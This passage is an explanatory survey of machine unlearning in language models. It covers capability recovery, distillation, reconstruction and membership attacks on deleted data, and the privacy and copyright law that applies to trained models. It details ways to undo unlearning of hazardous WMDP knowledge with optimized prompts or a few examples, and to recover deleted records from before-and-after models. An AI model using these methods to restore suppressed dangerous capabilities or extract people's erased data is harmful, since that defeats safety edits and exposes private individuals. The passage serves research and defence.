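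The two matched models had learned the same outputs, so the difference must come from the parameters they started with. The original model's parameters still contained structure from its Korean training that its outputs no longer showed. That structure may be only general features, such as patterns of grammar, that make the language quick to relearn, so the result doesn't show that the model could still recite particular Korean documents.

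Matching the reference's outputs therefore doesn't prove removal. The definition of exact unlearning covers every property of a model, including how well it does at Korean after a hundred steps of further training. The edited original fails on that property, so it doesn't meet the definition of data removal. It also fails the recovery standard for capability removal, because restoring its Korean takes much less training than teaching the language to a model that never had it. The experiment achieved very thorough output suppression. That may be enough for a model that people can reach only through a chat window, though matching the reference on ordinary text doesn't guarantee matching it on prompts written to break the suppression.

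### Starting again from a fresh network

The fresh network's result suggests a possible remedy, which is to train a new network to imitate the edited model's outputs. This is called *distillation*, and companies already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. A developer usually has no retrained reference to imitate, so Lee and colleagues first applied gradient difference, RMU or a third method that pushes the model towards random guessing on forget text, then distilled each edited model into a fresh network. The new networks relearned the forgotten skill much more slowly than the edited models, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The original edits needed labels for less than 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering needs labels for all of it.

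Distilling into a completely new network costs a lot of computation, so they also tried starting from a damaged copy of the edited model:

θ_new = (1 − α) · θ_edited + αβN

Here θ is the model's parameters, N is random noise, and β sets the scale of the noise. The copy is undamaged when α = 0 and keeps none of the edited model's parameters when α = 1. Higher values of α made the skill harder to relearn but required more distillation to repair the copy. At the strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of filtered models using 60% to 80% of the computation.

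The results were less clear when the researchers tested a real model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, on the WMDP questions. Damaging the model and repairing it through distillation slowed relearning, but scores on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they used too little text for the repair, only 0.015% as much as the model's original training used.

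A distilled model still learns from a model that was trained on the forget set, so a publisher whose papers were in that set could argue that they influenced the distilled model.

Lee has since argued more broadly, as a personal view, that training doesn't store any capability in a separate place, so removing one robustly means rebuilding much of the structure that supports it. The compute required should grow with the amount of structure, so the search for an unlearning method that is robust and uses little compute may be misguided. Lee also holds that damaging the parameters is necessary for removal but doesn't guarantee it, and that suppression that takes little compute may still be adequate for less serious risks. Lee sees distillation as a good opportunity to remove capabilities for developers who would distill their models anyway.

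That conclusion goes further than the experiments, which used small models and a few methods. Capabilities also seem to be partly concentrated in certain components. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, measured how much the components of three models affected their answers to the WMDP questions, and found that the top 20% accounted for between 47% and 58% of the total effect. Editing only selected parameters lowered one model's average WMDP accuracy from 62.1% to 38.9%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing, while keeping 95.8% of its performance on general tests. The edit also slowed recovery, but strong enough further training partly restored the capability. These results fit Lee's view so far.

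### When a recovery test teaches the facts again

Recovery tests are ambiguous because an edited model that does well after further training may have kept the knowledge all along or relearned it during that training.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, showed that this can happen even when the training questions look unrelated to the test questions. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and trained Phi-1.5 on a few hundred of them. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it couldn't already have learned about the authors. After the training, it did significantly better on questions about other authors, presumably because it had picked up patterns in how the authors and questions were written. If an unlearned model improved in the same way, a tester might conclude that it had never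 forgotten the authors.

They raise the same objection to attacks that use a specially optimized prompt. In an earlier experiment by Łucki and colleagues, a string of 100 tokens raised an unlearned model's accuracy on about 1,300 WMDP biology questions to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues calculate that the string could hold the answers itself:

- Capacity of the prompt: 100 × log₂(32,000) ≈ 1,500 bits, since each token is one of about 32,000.
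- Answers to 55% of the questions: 1,300 × log₂(4) × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits.

This shows only that the answers could fit. The attackers had optimized the string on fewer than ten questions, so it is hard to see how it could contain the answers to the other 1,290. Another result from Łucki and colleagues also weakens the objection. Five examples from outside the forget set raised an RMU-edited model's score on the biology questions from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% it scored before the edit. Five examples can hardly teach that much biology, but they could undo a disruption that the edit had applied to the whole topic.

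The answer format also affects the result. With the optimized prompt, the model got 53.9% of the biology questions right when it had to choose a letter, but only 26.3% when it had to write out its answer. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend testing several formats and limiting how much information a test can add.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test that retrains a model without reteaching it the facts being tested. They chose facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the exact years of historical events, and had the model unlearn all of them. Then they trained the edited model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Since learning some of the facts shouldn't reveal the others, correct answers on the rest must come from what is still in the parameters.

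Llama 3 recovered at least 88% of its original accuracy on facts from its main training after every unlearning method tested, as long as the edit hadn't badly damaged its other knowledge. Most of the knowledge had therefore survived, though the percentage somewhat overstates how much, because accuracy includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-choice questions, for example, 88% of that would be 52.8%, which is about 79% of the original's lead over the 25% expected from guessing.

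The result was different for randomly generated birthdays that they had added by fine-tuning. After they corrected an error in that dataset, the same test could no longer recover the birthdays. Tests on facts added by fine-tuning, as in TOFU and DUSK, may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it would be on knowledge from a model's main training.

The most general answer to the objection is to run the same test on the retrained reference model. Suppose an edited model scores 25% on a quiz and 60% after further training. If a reference that never had the knowledge goes from 25% to 58% with the same training, the training itself taught the edited model nearly all of what it gained. If the reference reaches only 30%, most of the edited model's gain came from knowledge the edit left behind. The experiment by Lee and colleagues includes this control, so it is strong evidence despite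 its small scale. Without a reference, a tester cannot tell whether recovery after 200 training steps is fast or slow.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* notes that evaluations of large models mostly rely on indirect measures rather than comparison with a reference model. A model trained on filtered data can sometimes stand in for the reference, but the filtering has to match the removal request. The stand-in should have trained on no virology if the request is to remove all virology, but on every other paper if the request is to remove only one. In the second case, the recovery test would have to use information found only in the removed paper.

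## When removal reveals what was removed

Even a perfect deletion can help an outsider find out what the developer deleted. A model retrained without a record doesn't depend on that record, but someone who downloaded the old model, or saved some of its answers, can compare the two versions. Much of the difference between them comes from the deleted record.

### Comparing two versions of a model

In ordinary membership inference, an attacker has one model and looks for examples on which the model does suspiciously well. This attack fails if the model does equally well on examples it wasn't trained on. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, gave the attacker two models, the original and one retrained from scratch on the same data minus one example.

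The attacker submits an example to both models and records the probabilities each assigns to the possible labels. A separate classifier uses these probabilities to judge whether the developer deleted that example. The attacker trains this classifier on practice models built from similar data, with deletions the attacker chose. The scores below are the chance that an attack ranks an example from the original training data above one that was never in it, so guessing scores 0.5.

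| Model and data | Attack on the original model alone | Attack on both versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, Insta-NY data | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| Decision tree, income data | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| DenseNet image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 0.630 | 0.881 |
| Small neural network, income data | 0.503 | 0.506 |
| Small image classifier, handwritten digits | 0.496 | 0.511 |

By this measure, people in the decision tree's training data were safer before they asked for deletion than afterwards. But the second version hardly helped against the two small networks, so the risk depends heavily on the model.

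Deleting one example only slightly affected the privacy of the others, with scores below 0.6. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) later did significantly better than earlier attacks on data that stayed in the model, using a method designed to compare the model before and after deletion.

### Working back to the deleted record

A more ambitious attacker might try to recover the deleted example itself. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) describes simple attacks that extract information about deleted examples from models for classification, regression and text generation. The mathematics is clearest for linear regression, which Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) studied in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*.

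Suppose a least-squares model predicts a number y from a list of features x by calculating xᵀθ, which means multiplying each feature by its parameter in θ and adding the results. Let X be the table of training examples, with one row per example. Let A = XᵀX, and let b be the sum of every example's features multiplied by its correct answer. The trained parameters satisfy Aθ = b. Deleting one example (x, y) subtracts xxᵀ from A and xy from b, so the retrained parameters θ' satisfy

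(A − xxᵀ)θ' = b − xy

Replacing b with Aθ and rearranging gives

A(θ − θ') = x(y − xᵀθ')

The expression in brackets on the right is a single number, the new model's error on the deleted example, so the left side is the deleted example's features multiplied by that error. Most such models have an intercept, which acts as a feature that equals 1 for every example. The intercept entry on the left side therefore equals the error, and dividing the whole list by it recovers the other features.

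Suppose a model predicts how many solos a choir member gets from the number of years they have been in the choir. The training data covers three singers with 0, 2 and 4 years in the choir, who got 0, 2 and 1 solos respectively. The best-fitting line is 0.5 + 0.25 × years. The third singer then asks for their data to be deleted, and the best-fitting line through the other two is 0 + 1 × years.

- The change in parameters, θ − θ', is (0.5, −0.75).
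- A has the rows (3, 6) and (6, 20), so A(θ − θ') is (−3, −12).
- Dividing by the first entry gives (1, 4), so the deleted singer had four years in the choir.
- The new model predicts four solos for that singer, and its error is −3, so the singer had one solo.

An attacker usually doesn't know A but can estimate it well from a public sample of similar people, because A depends on how the features vary together across the training data. It doesn't matter if the estimate is too large by a constant factor, since dividing by the intercept entry cancels the factor.

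Bertran and colleagues tested this on income records from the American Community Survey for New York, California and Texas. They retrained a linear model without one record at a time, estimated A from other people's records, and recovered the deleted features almost perfectly. Standard membership inference on one version of these models did little better than guessing. The equation holds only approximately for logistic regression and support vector machines (another simple type of classifier), but many of the reconstructed records were very similar to the originals. The attack also produced recognizable copies of pictures deleted from simple image classifiers. It requires the parameters of both versions of the model, and the researchers tested it only on deletions of one example at a time.

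The equation also shows that deleting an unusual example reveals more, because it changes the parameters more. If the remaining data already predicts the deleted example perfectly, the error is zero, the parameters don't change, and the attacker learns nothing. If language models behave similarly, deleting the choir's page would reveal more than deleting a typical virology paper.

### Why exact retraining doesn't prevent this

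Exact unlearning guarantees that the new model is indistinguishable from one never trained on the deleted data. This guarantee does not cover the old model or what someone can learn from the two models together. Perfect retraining actually helps the attacker, because the equation above is exact only if θ' is what retraining would produce.

Certified removal can have the same weakness. In the method of Guo and colleagues, anyone with the weights before and after removal, w* and w⁻, and a good estimate of the Hessian H can reverse the Newton step, since H(w⁻ − w*) = Δ, the deleted example's contribution. The random noise from the original training affects both versions, so it doesn't hide the difference between them. This conclusion follows from the formula, not from the experiments of Bertran and colleagues, which used retrained models.

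Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Breaking the Gold Standard* that comparing a language model's versions from before and after deletion can help recover the deleted text. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and the smaller Phi-1.5 on several datasets, then started again from the pretrained models and fine-tuned them without a tenth of the data. The attacker knows how a deleted passage begins and tries to recover the rest by starting from the new model's predictions and exaggerating the difference between them and the old model's, which makes the deleted text more likely. The table shows how often each approach reproduced the rest of the passage exactly.

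| Model and deleted data | New model alone | Old model alone | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-1.5, news articles | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama 2, news articles | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Phi-1.5, biology papers | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Llama 2, biology papers | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

On invented medical records, the figures were 0%, 14% and 21%. Retraining therefore protected the records very well against anyone who had only the new model. When someone had both models, much of the leak came from the old one, which later deletions cannot affect. Comparing the two models added most to the leak when the old model had memorized a moderate amount, and the advantage of comparing them shrank with more rounds of fine-tuning.

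This is a practical concern for open-weight models because anyone can keep an old copy. If a model is available only through a chat window, the attacker would need to have saved the old model's probabilities for the right passages, and many services don't show probabilities.

### Traces in a single model

An edited model can reveal what was deleted even to someone who never had the old version. Gradient ascent, for example, can push the probability of a deleted text far below its probability under the retrained reference. Suppose a retrained model gives every possible ending of the choir secretary's number about the same probability. If an edited model makes one ending a thousand times less likely than the rest, that ending is probably the real one.

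Real models don't spread their guesses so evenly, and the evidence for this sign is weak. In *FUMA*, Mou, Deepak and colleagues edited versions of Llama 2 to forget one question and its answer, then tried to pick out that question from five candidates.

| Evidence used | Correct first choice, candidates from all topics |
| --- | --- |
| Guessing | 20.0% |
| The model's written answers, judged by GPT-4 | 22.5% |
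| How unlikely the model finds the question | 19.8% |
| Size of the gradient | 40.5% |
| Gradient in the edited layers compared with the other layers | 99.0% |

The last method also found the right question 90% of the time among 2,878 possibilities. But it needs the model's parameters and relies on the researchers having made the edit in small add-on layers. It might work less well if a developer merged those layers into the rest of the model or edited all the parameters. The edits were also unusually intense, with 600 passes over a single question.

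Detecting that someone has edited a model seems to be easier. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell original models from edited ones. Its accuracy could exceed 90% even when the prompts had nothing to do with the forgotten topic, and edits to larger models were easier to detect. They studied RMU and NPO, using hazardous knowledge as the forget set. In their presentation of the work, they note that the traces were especially clear in the model's internal activations, which ordinary users can't inspect. They also report there that output statistics can show whether a given text was in the forget set. That differs from the near-chance results for Llama 2, possibly because removing a whole topic changes a model more than removing one question.

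### Refusals that point to a secret

Some methods train a model to refuse questions about the forgotten data, and these refusals can reveal more than low probabilities do. Suppose a hospital's chatbot answers questions about hundreds of patients but refuses to discuss one patient's HIV treatment. The refusal keeps the details private, but an outsider can guess the reason for it.

Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, tested whether an attacker could find such refusals without knowing what the model had been made to forget. They used three unlearning methods on three models and three benchmarks. The attacker had only the model's written replies and a list of questions that the developer had not asked the model to forget. The attack put different names into those questions and looked for unusual refusals. It identified the forgotten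 person, or pair of names, in every setting where the model had forgotten only one.

The attack also recovered much of what the model had learned to refuse. On one benchmark, a model unlearned with NPO gave replies that shared no words with the forgotten answers, a perfect score on the usual test. The attack still recovered 96.1% of the forgotten questions, counting a question as recovered if it produced one on the same topic. Averaged over the benchmarks, recovery rates for the three methods ranged from 78% to 97%.

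Depending on the method, 20% to 47% of the questions the attack reported were false alarms, meaning they were not in the forget set. The attack also relies on the forgotten name appearing in other questions, so it might miss a person if the model had learned nothing else about them. Even so, the experiment shows that unlearning can hide an answer without hiding that something was removed.

This is a problem for any attempt to protect the choir secretary by training a model not to discuss her health. If the model speculates about everyone else in the choir, its refusal singles her out. A rule against speculating about any named person's health would protect her better, because a refusal would then reveal nothing about her.

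### When one person's deletion exposes another

Deletion can also affect people who did not request it. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) trained 200,000 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 to measure how easily membership inference could identify each of its 50,000 training pictures. They then removed the 5,000 pictures that were easiest to identify and trained new models on the rest.

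The attack was set to wrongly flag only 0.01% of pictures outside the training data. At that setting, it originally identified 1.5% of the pictures in the training data. It identified only 0.1% of the 45,000 safest pictures, so the same rate was expected after the others were removed. The actual rate was 0.6%. Pictures that had been hard to identify became easier to identify, much as peeling an onion exposes the next layer.

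The researchers ruled out several explanations. Their measurements were almost perfectly repeatable, and removing 5,000 random pictures or the 5,000 safest ones had no such effect. Duplicates in the dataset didn't explain it either. The researchers also tested whether removing the unusual pictures had freed capacity for the model to memorize others, but the newly exposed pictures stayed exposed after they added 5,000 unusual pictures from a different dataset.

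The best explanation is that unusual pictures hide similar ones from the attack. Removing all 5,000 raised the attack's accuracy from 71% to 90% on the ten most affected pictures without duplicates. Removing only the 25 most influential pictures for each one produced more than half of this increase. For ten pictures chosen at random, the same procedure raised accuracy only from 67% to 71%.

Unlike the comparison attacks, this effect doesn't require the old model. The new models were trained from scratch on the remaining pictures, so the removal was exact. A privacy check's finding that someone's data is safe may therefore stop being true when other people's data is removed. Carlini and colleagues suggest that an attacker could choose which deletions to request to expose a particular person. They inferred this from the experiments but did not test it against a real deletion service. The experiments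 also do not measure the effect in language models.

### Defences and what they cost

Developers can reduce the risk by showing users less of the model's output, obscuring the effect of each record, or deleting records in groups. The figures below, from Chen, Zhang and colleagues, are for comparison attacks on logistic regression models trained on the Insta-NY data. A score of 0.5 again means the attack does no better than guessing.

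| Defence | Attack score without it | Attack score with it | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Show only the highest probability | 0.976 | 0.947 | Users get less information |
| Show only the predicted label | 0.976 | 0.546 | Users don't learn how confident the model is |
| Flatten the probabilities | 0.976 | 0.635 | Only works for certain models |
| Train both versions with differential privacy, ε = 4.64 | 0.976 | 0.519 | Lower accuracy |
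| Delete 0.2% of the training data at once | 0.972 | 0.842 | Some people wait longer for deletion |

The score may overstate the protection gained by hiding the probabilities, because an attacker can sometimes estimate them by asking many slightly different questions. Hiding them is also useless for open-weight models.

Differential privacy has the strongest theoretical basis. If the developer uses it for the original training and draws fresh noise for the retraining, seeing both models can change an observer's odds that a record was ever in the data by a factor of at most e^ε, ignoring δ. With ε = 4.64, that factor is about 100. The tested attack did little better than guessing, but the guarantee does not rule out a much better one. A much smaller ε would give a stronger guarantee and usually a less accurate model.

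Adding noise to hide what was deleted can severely reduce a language model's performance. Wu, Pang and colleagues added noise during fine-tuning until an attacker gained little from having both the old and new models rather than just the old one. With that much noise, the model did barely better on the retained data than before any fine-tuning. They also tried to disguise the deletion by adding unrelated text to the retraining data. Even ten times as much unrelated text as deleted text reduced extraction only slightly, and it more than doubled the computation.

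Batching works because it mixes the deleted records together. In the linear case, deleting several examples at once gives

A(θ − θ') = Σ xᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢᵀθ')

so the attacker gets a weighted sum of all their features and can't generally separate them. The protection is weaker if the attacker already knows most of the people in the batch. Waiting for a larger batch improves privacy, but everyone's data stays in the live model in the meantime, which may conflict with legal duties of erasure. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, lists deliberate postponement among the effective defences.

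Sharded training also helps. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues averaged the outputs of five separately trained models, their attack became less accurate because each record influenced only one of the five. However, sharding also makes the model itself somewhat less accurate.

### Overshooting the target

Under the two-sided (ε, δ) definition of data removal, overshooting the retrained reference is an error, as is falling short of it. If an edited model gives a deleted text too low a probability compared with the retrained reference, the gap can reveal the deletion.

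Overshooting can help an outsider identify deleted texts. Suppose the outsider has a long list of texts, of which the developer deleted one in 1,000 and never used the rest. The edited model gives a suspiciously low probability to 90% of the deleted texts but only 1% of the unused ones. If a text on the list gets such a low probability, the chance that the developer deleted it rises from 0.1% to about 8%. Under a certificate with ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, the odds could rise by a factor of only about 1.1 instead of 90, so the chance would stay close to 0.1%.

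The experiments with refusals show that overshooting can reveal what was removed. It is much less certain how often low probabilities alone would expose a deleted text in practice, because the results for Llama 2 were near chance.

Some remedies could make overshooting worse. Hsu and colleagues propose extra training that penalizes an edited classifier for recognizing slightly altered versions of forgotten pictures. But a retrained classifier would recognize many of those pictures without having trained on them, so too much of this extra training would create a new difference between the edited classifier and the retrained one.

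Capability removal has no such lower limit, because the aim is less ability. Multiple-choice tests are a partial exception. A model that scored 5% on a long test with four choices per question would have to recognize the right answers to avoid them, so the best result is a score near 25%.

A gap in a model's abilities can still show what its developer considered dangerous. If a model discusses forty viruses in detail but fails on every question about one mutation in the forty-first, an outsider might wonder why. *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the *FUMA* study, warns that traces of unlearning may reveal the internal policies of a model's creators.

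The experiments support part of this argument by showing that outsiders can sometimes detect an edit and identify a forgotten name or question. They don't measure whether a gap in hazardous knowledge would lead anyone to a danger they didn't already know about, or help them cause harm.

A gap in a model's knowledge of a broad topic probably reveals little. It is well known that developers worry about bioweapons, and Moonshot announced that it had removed material on cyberattacks. A narrow gap is more informative because it could draw attention to an obscure technique. The developer could hide the gap by also removing related knowledge, but legitimate users would then lose more.

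## What data-protection and copyright law ask of a trained model

A legal duty can apply to the training data a company stores, the parameters of its model, or the model's outputs, and a company can meet one of these duties while failing another. Privacy law does not always require data removal. Some rulings require only that information stop appearing, while some orders require a company to destroy a whole model. Copyright duties vary in the same way, and courts disagree about whether a model contains copies.

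### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have an organization erase their personal data, but only on certain grounds, such as when the organization no longer needs the data, the person has withdrawn consent or successfully objected, or the processing was unlawful. The organization normally has a month to respond, plus two more for complex requests.

The right to erasure has exceptions for freedom of expression, legal obligations, public health, legal claims, and research or archiving that erasure would seriously impair. A newspaper could probably rely on the exception for freedom of expression to refuse a former minister's request to erase its report of his bribery trial.

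Article 17 doesn't mention trained models, and the GDPR doesn't define erasure. The duty to erase clearly covers a stored copy of the choir's page. It covers a model's parameters only if they contain personal data, and regulators have disagreed about whether they do. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in July 2024 that a large language model stores no personal data, so people's rights apply to a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Bogen and colleagues point out that it would be extreme to read Article 17 as requiring a whole model to be deleted at one person's request, since the model also learned from everybody else's data.

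### When a model counts as anonymous

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different view from Hamburg's in Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December. It held that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* (2024) reports that regulators must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in its training data, directly or through queries, by any means they are reasonably likely to use.

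This test concerns the model's parameters, but most of the evidence comes from its outputs and from attacks on it. The Board lists membership inference, reconstruction and the recitation of training data among the things to test for, but sets no numerical threshold. Suppose a model prints the secretary's number in one of every 100,000 replies to a certain prompt. Someone who collects 100,000 replies has about a 63% chance of getting the number at least once, but would still have to recognize it among the wrong ones.

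The test depends little on whether a model matches the retrained reference. A model could differ from its reference in many ways without revealing anything about anyone, and a model retrained without the choir's contact page would still hold personal data if the number appeared on other pages.

If a company trained a model on personal data unlawfully, regulators can fine it, temporarily limit its processing, or order it to erase part or all of the dataset or retrain the model, according to *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, a summary by the law firm CMS. William Fry, another law firm, adds that in severe cases a regulator can order the company to destroy the whole model. *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models* notes that a regulator can order deletion on its own initiative.

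A company can also escape some of the consequences by making the model anonymous. According to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, unlawful training should not affect the lawfulness of later use if the company can show that it involves no personal data. Much of the model's ability may still come from the unlawful data, so the Board's position allows an influence that removing the data would eliminate. The regulator can still penalize the original training.

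### Delisting without deletion

Search engine delisting is the clearest example of a privacy duty that requires suppression. When someone wins a delisting request, the search engine stops showing certain links in results for that person's name. The linked pages stay online, and other search terms can still lead to them.

In September 2019, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Google v CNIL* that EU law requires Google to delist links only on the versions of its search engine for EU member states. France's regulator, the CNIL, had wanted them delisted on every version worldwide. Under the ruling, Google must also take measures that prevent or seriously discourage people in the EU from reaching the links through a search on the name. The court treated delisting as an exercise of the right to erasure in Article 17, even though delisting removes nothing from the original website.

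Bogen and colleagues cite such rulings as examples of suppressing information where it can't be deleted. A chatbot company could argue that filtering its replies should also be enough. The comparison is imperfect, because the newspaper or other publisher often has its own legal right to keep a page online, whereas a chatbot company would be keeping the information in its own model. The ruling doesn't settle whether that difference matters.

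### California's definition and the FTC's orders

California's privacy law gives people a right to have businesses delete their personal information. Under an amendment in force since January 2025, such information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". The law therefore covers a model based on what it can output, whether or not anyone can locate the information in its parameters. The amendment does not specify whether a system still counts as capable if a filter reliably blocks the information.

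The choir secretary probably couldn't use this law even if she lived in California. The right to delete covers information a business collected from the person making the request, and the law largely excludes lawfully public information. The right would be more useful to someone who typed a phone number into a chatbot and later learned that the company had trained on the conversation. The business would have 45 days to respond, or 90 with an extension.

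The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further and required companies to delete models. In a 2021 settlement, it ordered the photo-app developer Everalbum to delete the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts, along with any models or algorithms developed with users' photos or videos. The FTC had accused Everalbum of misleading users about facial recognition and the deletion of their data. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built with data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without proper parental consent.

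Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. It depends on how a company obtained its data, not on whether the model can reveal anything about the people involved. A new model trained without the forbidden data would satisfy such an order, but an edited model probably would not, because the company would still have used that data to develop it. Both cases settled, so neither showed how a court would apply the remedy to a language model trained on trillions of words, only a few of which were obtained unlawfully.

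### One erasure request, four responses

Suppose the choir secretary lives in the EU and asks a chatbot company to erase her phone number. She has a valid ground under Article 17, no exception applies, and the model can recite the number. Only the choir's page lists it. The company could respond in four ways:

| Response | Number in the stored training data | Number in the parameters | Number in the chatbot's replies |
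| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the page from the corpus and leave the model alone | Gone | Still there | Can still appear |
| Delete the page and retrain from scratch | Gone | Gone | Appears only by a lucky guess or through live web search |
| Edit the finished model | Still there unless the company also deletes the page | Perhaps still recoverable | Usually stops appearing |
| Filter the replies | Still there unless the company also deletes the page | Still there | Usually stops appearing |

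Deleting the page from the corpus meets the company's duty for stored data. If the parameters also count as personal data, the duty extends to them, and only retraining clearly meets it. An edit might be enough, but the company would need evidence that nobody could reasonably recover the number. Such evidence is hardest to get for an open-weight model, because others can train it further and recover facts that the edited model no longer outputs.

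A filter leaves the stored page and the parameters unchanged, and the company has to keep something to compare replies with. It could store a hash, which is a scrambled code, instead of the number itself. But someone who knows all but seven digits could use a computer to hash all ten million possibilities and see which one matches. The company would therefore still be holding personal data about her, although only to protect her.

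The company could delete the page and install the filter now, then leave the page out of the training data for its next model. If it trains a new model every six months, the old parameters might hold her number for up to half a year after her request. This is probably the most practical answer, but it's unclear from Article 17 whether it would be quick enough.

The right response also depends on her complaint. If she objects that the company had no right to train on her data, filtering the replies doesn't address her objection. Bogen and colleagues add that a person with this complaint might not mind if the model can still make inferences about her from data the company used lawfully. If her complaint is that strangers keep calling her, a filter addresses the problem directly and retraining may not, because the chatbot might still find her number through web search.

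A chatbot could also invent a wrong number and attribute it to her. The GDPR separately requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. But no training document contains the invented number, so the forget set is empty and the model already matches its retrained reference. Her complaint is still about privacy, but removing training data can't resolve it.

### Whether a model contains copies

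Copyright law gives rightholders control over certain copies of their works, so a court must first establish where the copies are. A company copies works when it assembles a training set, and the trained model and its outputs may contain further copies. Courts in Munich and London reached opposite conclusions about whether a model contains copies within a week of each other in November 2025, and the Munich court has since ruled against a second company.

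| Case | Copies made for training | Copies in the model | Copies in the outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Getty Images v Stability AI*, London, 4 November 2025 | Getty dropped the claim | No | Getty dropped the claim |
| *GEMA v OpenAI*, Munich, 11 November 2025 | Assembling the dataset was lawful | Yes, of memorized song lyrics | Yes |
| *GEMA v Suno*, Munich, 31 July 2026 | Unlawful | Yes, of memorized songs | Yes |

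GEMA is a German organization that collects royalties for songwriters. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court treated both the lyrics memorized in the model and the lyrics shown to users as reproductions. EU law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections to find patterns. The court accepted that this exception covered copies made to assemble the training data, but found that it did not cover memorization during training.

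The second Munich case concerned Suno, a music generator, and six well-known songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Münchner Gericht schützt Musiker gegen KI-Nutzung* (2026) reports that the presiding judge, Elke Schwager, who had also presided over the OpenAI case, said copyright can't disappear between training and output if a song goes in and comes out recognizable. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard some detail but still count as copies.

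The London case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Getty, a picture agency, argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the UK. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy. But Latham & Watkins' *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025) reports that Getty lost the claim because the court found that the model did not contain or store reproductions of the works it was trained on.

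The courts may disagree partly because they had different evidence, since how much a model memorizes varies from one text or picture to another. GEMA had evidence that the models could reproduce particular songs, and a model may memorize a famous chorus while retaining nothing recognizable of most photographs. Both courts could therefore be right about the works in front of them. But The Freelance describes the Suno ruling as directly contradicting the London one, and the courts' general statements about what models store are hard to reconcile.

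Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the Munich court stretched the meaning of reproduction by applying it to memorization that happens as a side effect of training, and that this undermines the purpose of the text-and-data-mining exception. The objection has some force, since permission to analyse a collection is less useful if any resulting memorization is unlawful. But a rightholder can fairly reply that a company analysing patterns doesn't need a model that can output the lyrics.

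None of these rulings is final. *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that the OpenAI case was still under appeal at the end of July 2026, and that the Suno judgment was not yet final. Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025, according to Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the appeal went to the Court of Appeal in 2026.

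### What would satisfy the Munich court

Popular lyrics appear on many websites, so under the Munich court's reasoning, OpenAI's forget set would have to contain every copy, and probably long quotations too, whoever posted them. Song lyrics are therefore more like the virus than the phone number in having many sources, although the unwanted content is at least a specific string of words.

A model trained to withhold lyrics might still infringe. If the parameters count as a copy because lyrics can be extracted from them, lyrics that return after a little further training are arguably still stored. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court recognized how hard it is to remove training data from a finished model, but still made providers responsible for preventing further infringement. The firm suggests that in practice this may mean filters,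 internal rules on outputs, and licences or retraining for future versions, but the court didn't approve any of these measures as sufficient.

Suppression helped Stability AI in Getty's lawsuit in London. Getty dropped its main copyright claims before judgment, partly because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in the UK and partly because Stability AI had blocked the prompts that produced infringing pictures (Farmaki, 2025). Blocking prompts doesn't change a model's parameters, so it would not address a finding that the parameters themselves contain copies.

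### The first European Court of Justice case

The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on generative AI and copyright. Its first such case is *Like Company v Google*, in which a Hungarian publisher complains about Google's use of its news articles in Gemini. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar published his advisory opinion on 3 November 2026. The judges often follow such opinions but don't have to.

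Szpunar (2026) recommends in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that the court decline to answer the questions about training, because nothing supports the assumption that Gemini trained on the publisher's articles. He discusses training anyway, warning that some of his views on it are provisional, and concludes that it involves reproducing works. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EuGH-Gutachten* that Szpunar thinks the text-and-data-mining exception usually permits this, but that developers must have lawful access to the works and may not take them from obvious pirate sites.

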